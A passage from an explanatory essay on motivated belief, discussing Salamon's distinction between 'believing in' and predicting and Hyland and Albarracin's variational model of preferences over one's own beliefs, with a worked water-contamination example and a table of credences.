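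Someone writing a difficult email, for example, might "believe in" finishing it in three hours. That target guides her work as a goal does, by helping her decide how long to spend on each sentence, even though she may know that something usually goes wrong and that she will probably need more time. Salamon says it took about 20 hours of practice with difficult games to learn to play wholeheartedly for a win without expecting one. Salamon's view is closer to Byrnes's than it first appears, because it treats "believing in" and predicting as distinct skills that people can use together.

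*Believing In* also proposes a test for deception. When a chief executive gives a speech to inspire the staff, we can ask whether it would still work if they could see the process that produced it. The same test distinguishes the runner from the thirsty woman. The runner can admit that she believes she will run partly because believing it will get her running, and still believe it. If the thirsty woman admitted that she believed the water was clean because she wanted a drink, she would have no reason to go on believing it.

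### Preferences over one's own beliefs

People do sometimes believe what they would like to be true, and Hyland and Albarracin (2025), in *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds*, model this as a choice. Their agent has preferences about its own beliefs, and picks the new credences q that maximize

liking(q) + α × (average ln P(evidence given state)) − λ × KL(q‖old credences)

The first term is how much the agent likes having these beliefs, perhaps because they are comforting or because its friends share them. In the second, α is how much it cares about explaining the evidence. The last is the cost of changing its mind, with λ as the price. If the agent likes a belief in proportion to its credence in it, the best choice works out as

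q(state) ∝ old credence × P(evidence given state)^(α/λ) × exp(liking of state/λ)

If it likes all beliefs equally and α equals λ, this is ordinary conditioning. Suppose the thirsty woman would like to believe that the water is clean, so her liking is 1 for that belief and 0 for the belief that it is contaminated. Before she reads the notice, her credence that the water is clean is 0.90.

| | α | λ | Credence in clean water after the notice |
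|---|---|---|---|
| No preference | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Prefers clean | 1 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Prefers clean, cares less about evidence | 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Prefers clean, finds change costly | 1 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Prefers clean, cares more about evidence | 2 | 1 | 0.02 |

The exponential here is meant to describe people, but the same exponential was a defect to repair under control as inference, where it made the lucky gambler overconfident. The last row shows that caring more about evidence doesn't always improve a belief. With α at 2 and λ at 1, she counts the notice twice and becomes more certain of contamination than she should be.

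The model also predicts that the same evidence can move people's credences apart. If another guest started with the same credences but preferred to believe that the water was contaminated, his credence in clean water after the notice would be 0.08, compared with her 0.40. In their simulations, Hyland and Albarracin find that the credences of such agents move closer together as α or λ rises, though not necessarily to the credence that conditioning would give. A very high λ, for example, keeps both agents near their starting credences.

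In another simulation, an agent chooses which of two pieces of evidence to look at. One supports the belief it prefers but would require a large change of mind, and the other contradicts that belief but would require only a small change. The agent picks the supporting evidence when the penalty for changing its mind is low, and switches to the contradicting evidence when the penalty rises above a certain level. If the supporting evidence also requires less change, the agent always picks it, which resembles people's bias towards sources they already agree with.

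Hyland and Albarracin argue that such biases can be reasonable responses to real costs, including social ones. They cite studies in which American partisans greatly overestimated the hostility they would face from their own side for dissenting. But they haven't yet tested the model against data. If modelers can freely choose what the agent likes to believe, the model could fit almost any change of mind, so a serious test would have to measure people's preferences about their beliefs independently.

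In this model, wishful thinking requires a preference that is separate from the credences it distorts. The model also leaves out most of what an agent does with its beliefs, and Hyland and Albarracin say that connecting motivation to action needs further work. The model treats a preference for believing that one will run the same way as a preference for believing that the water is clean, although only the first belief can help make itself true.
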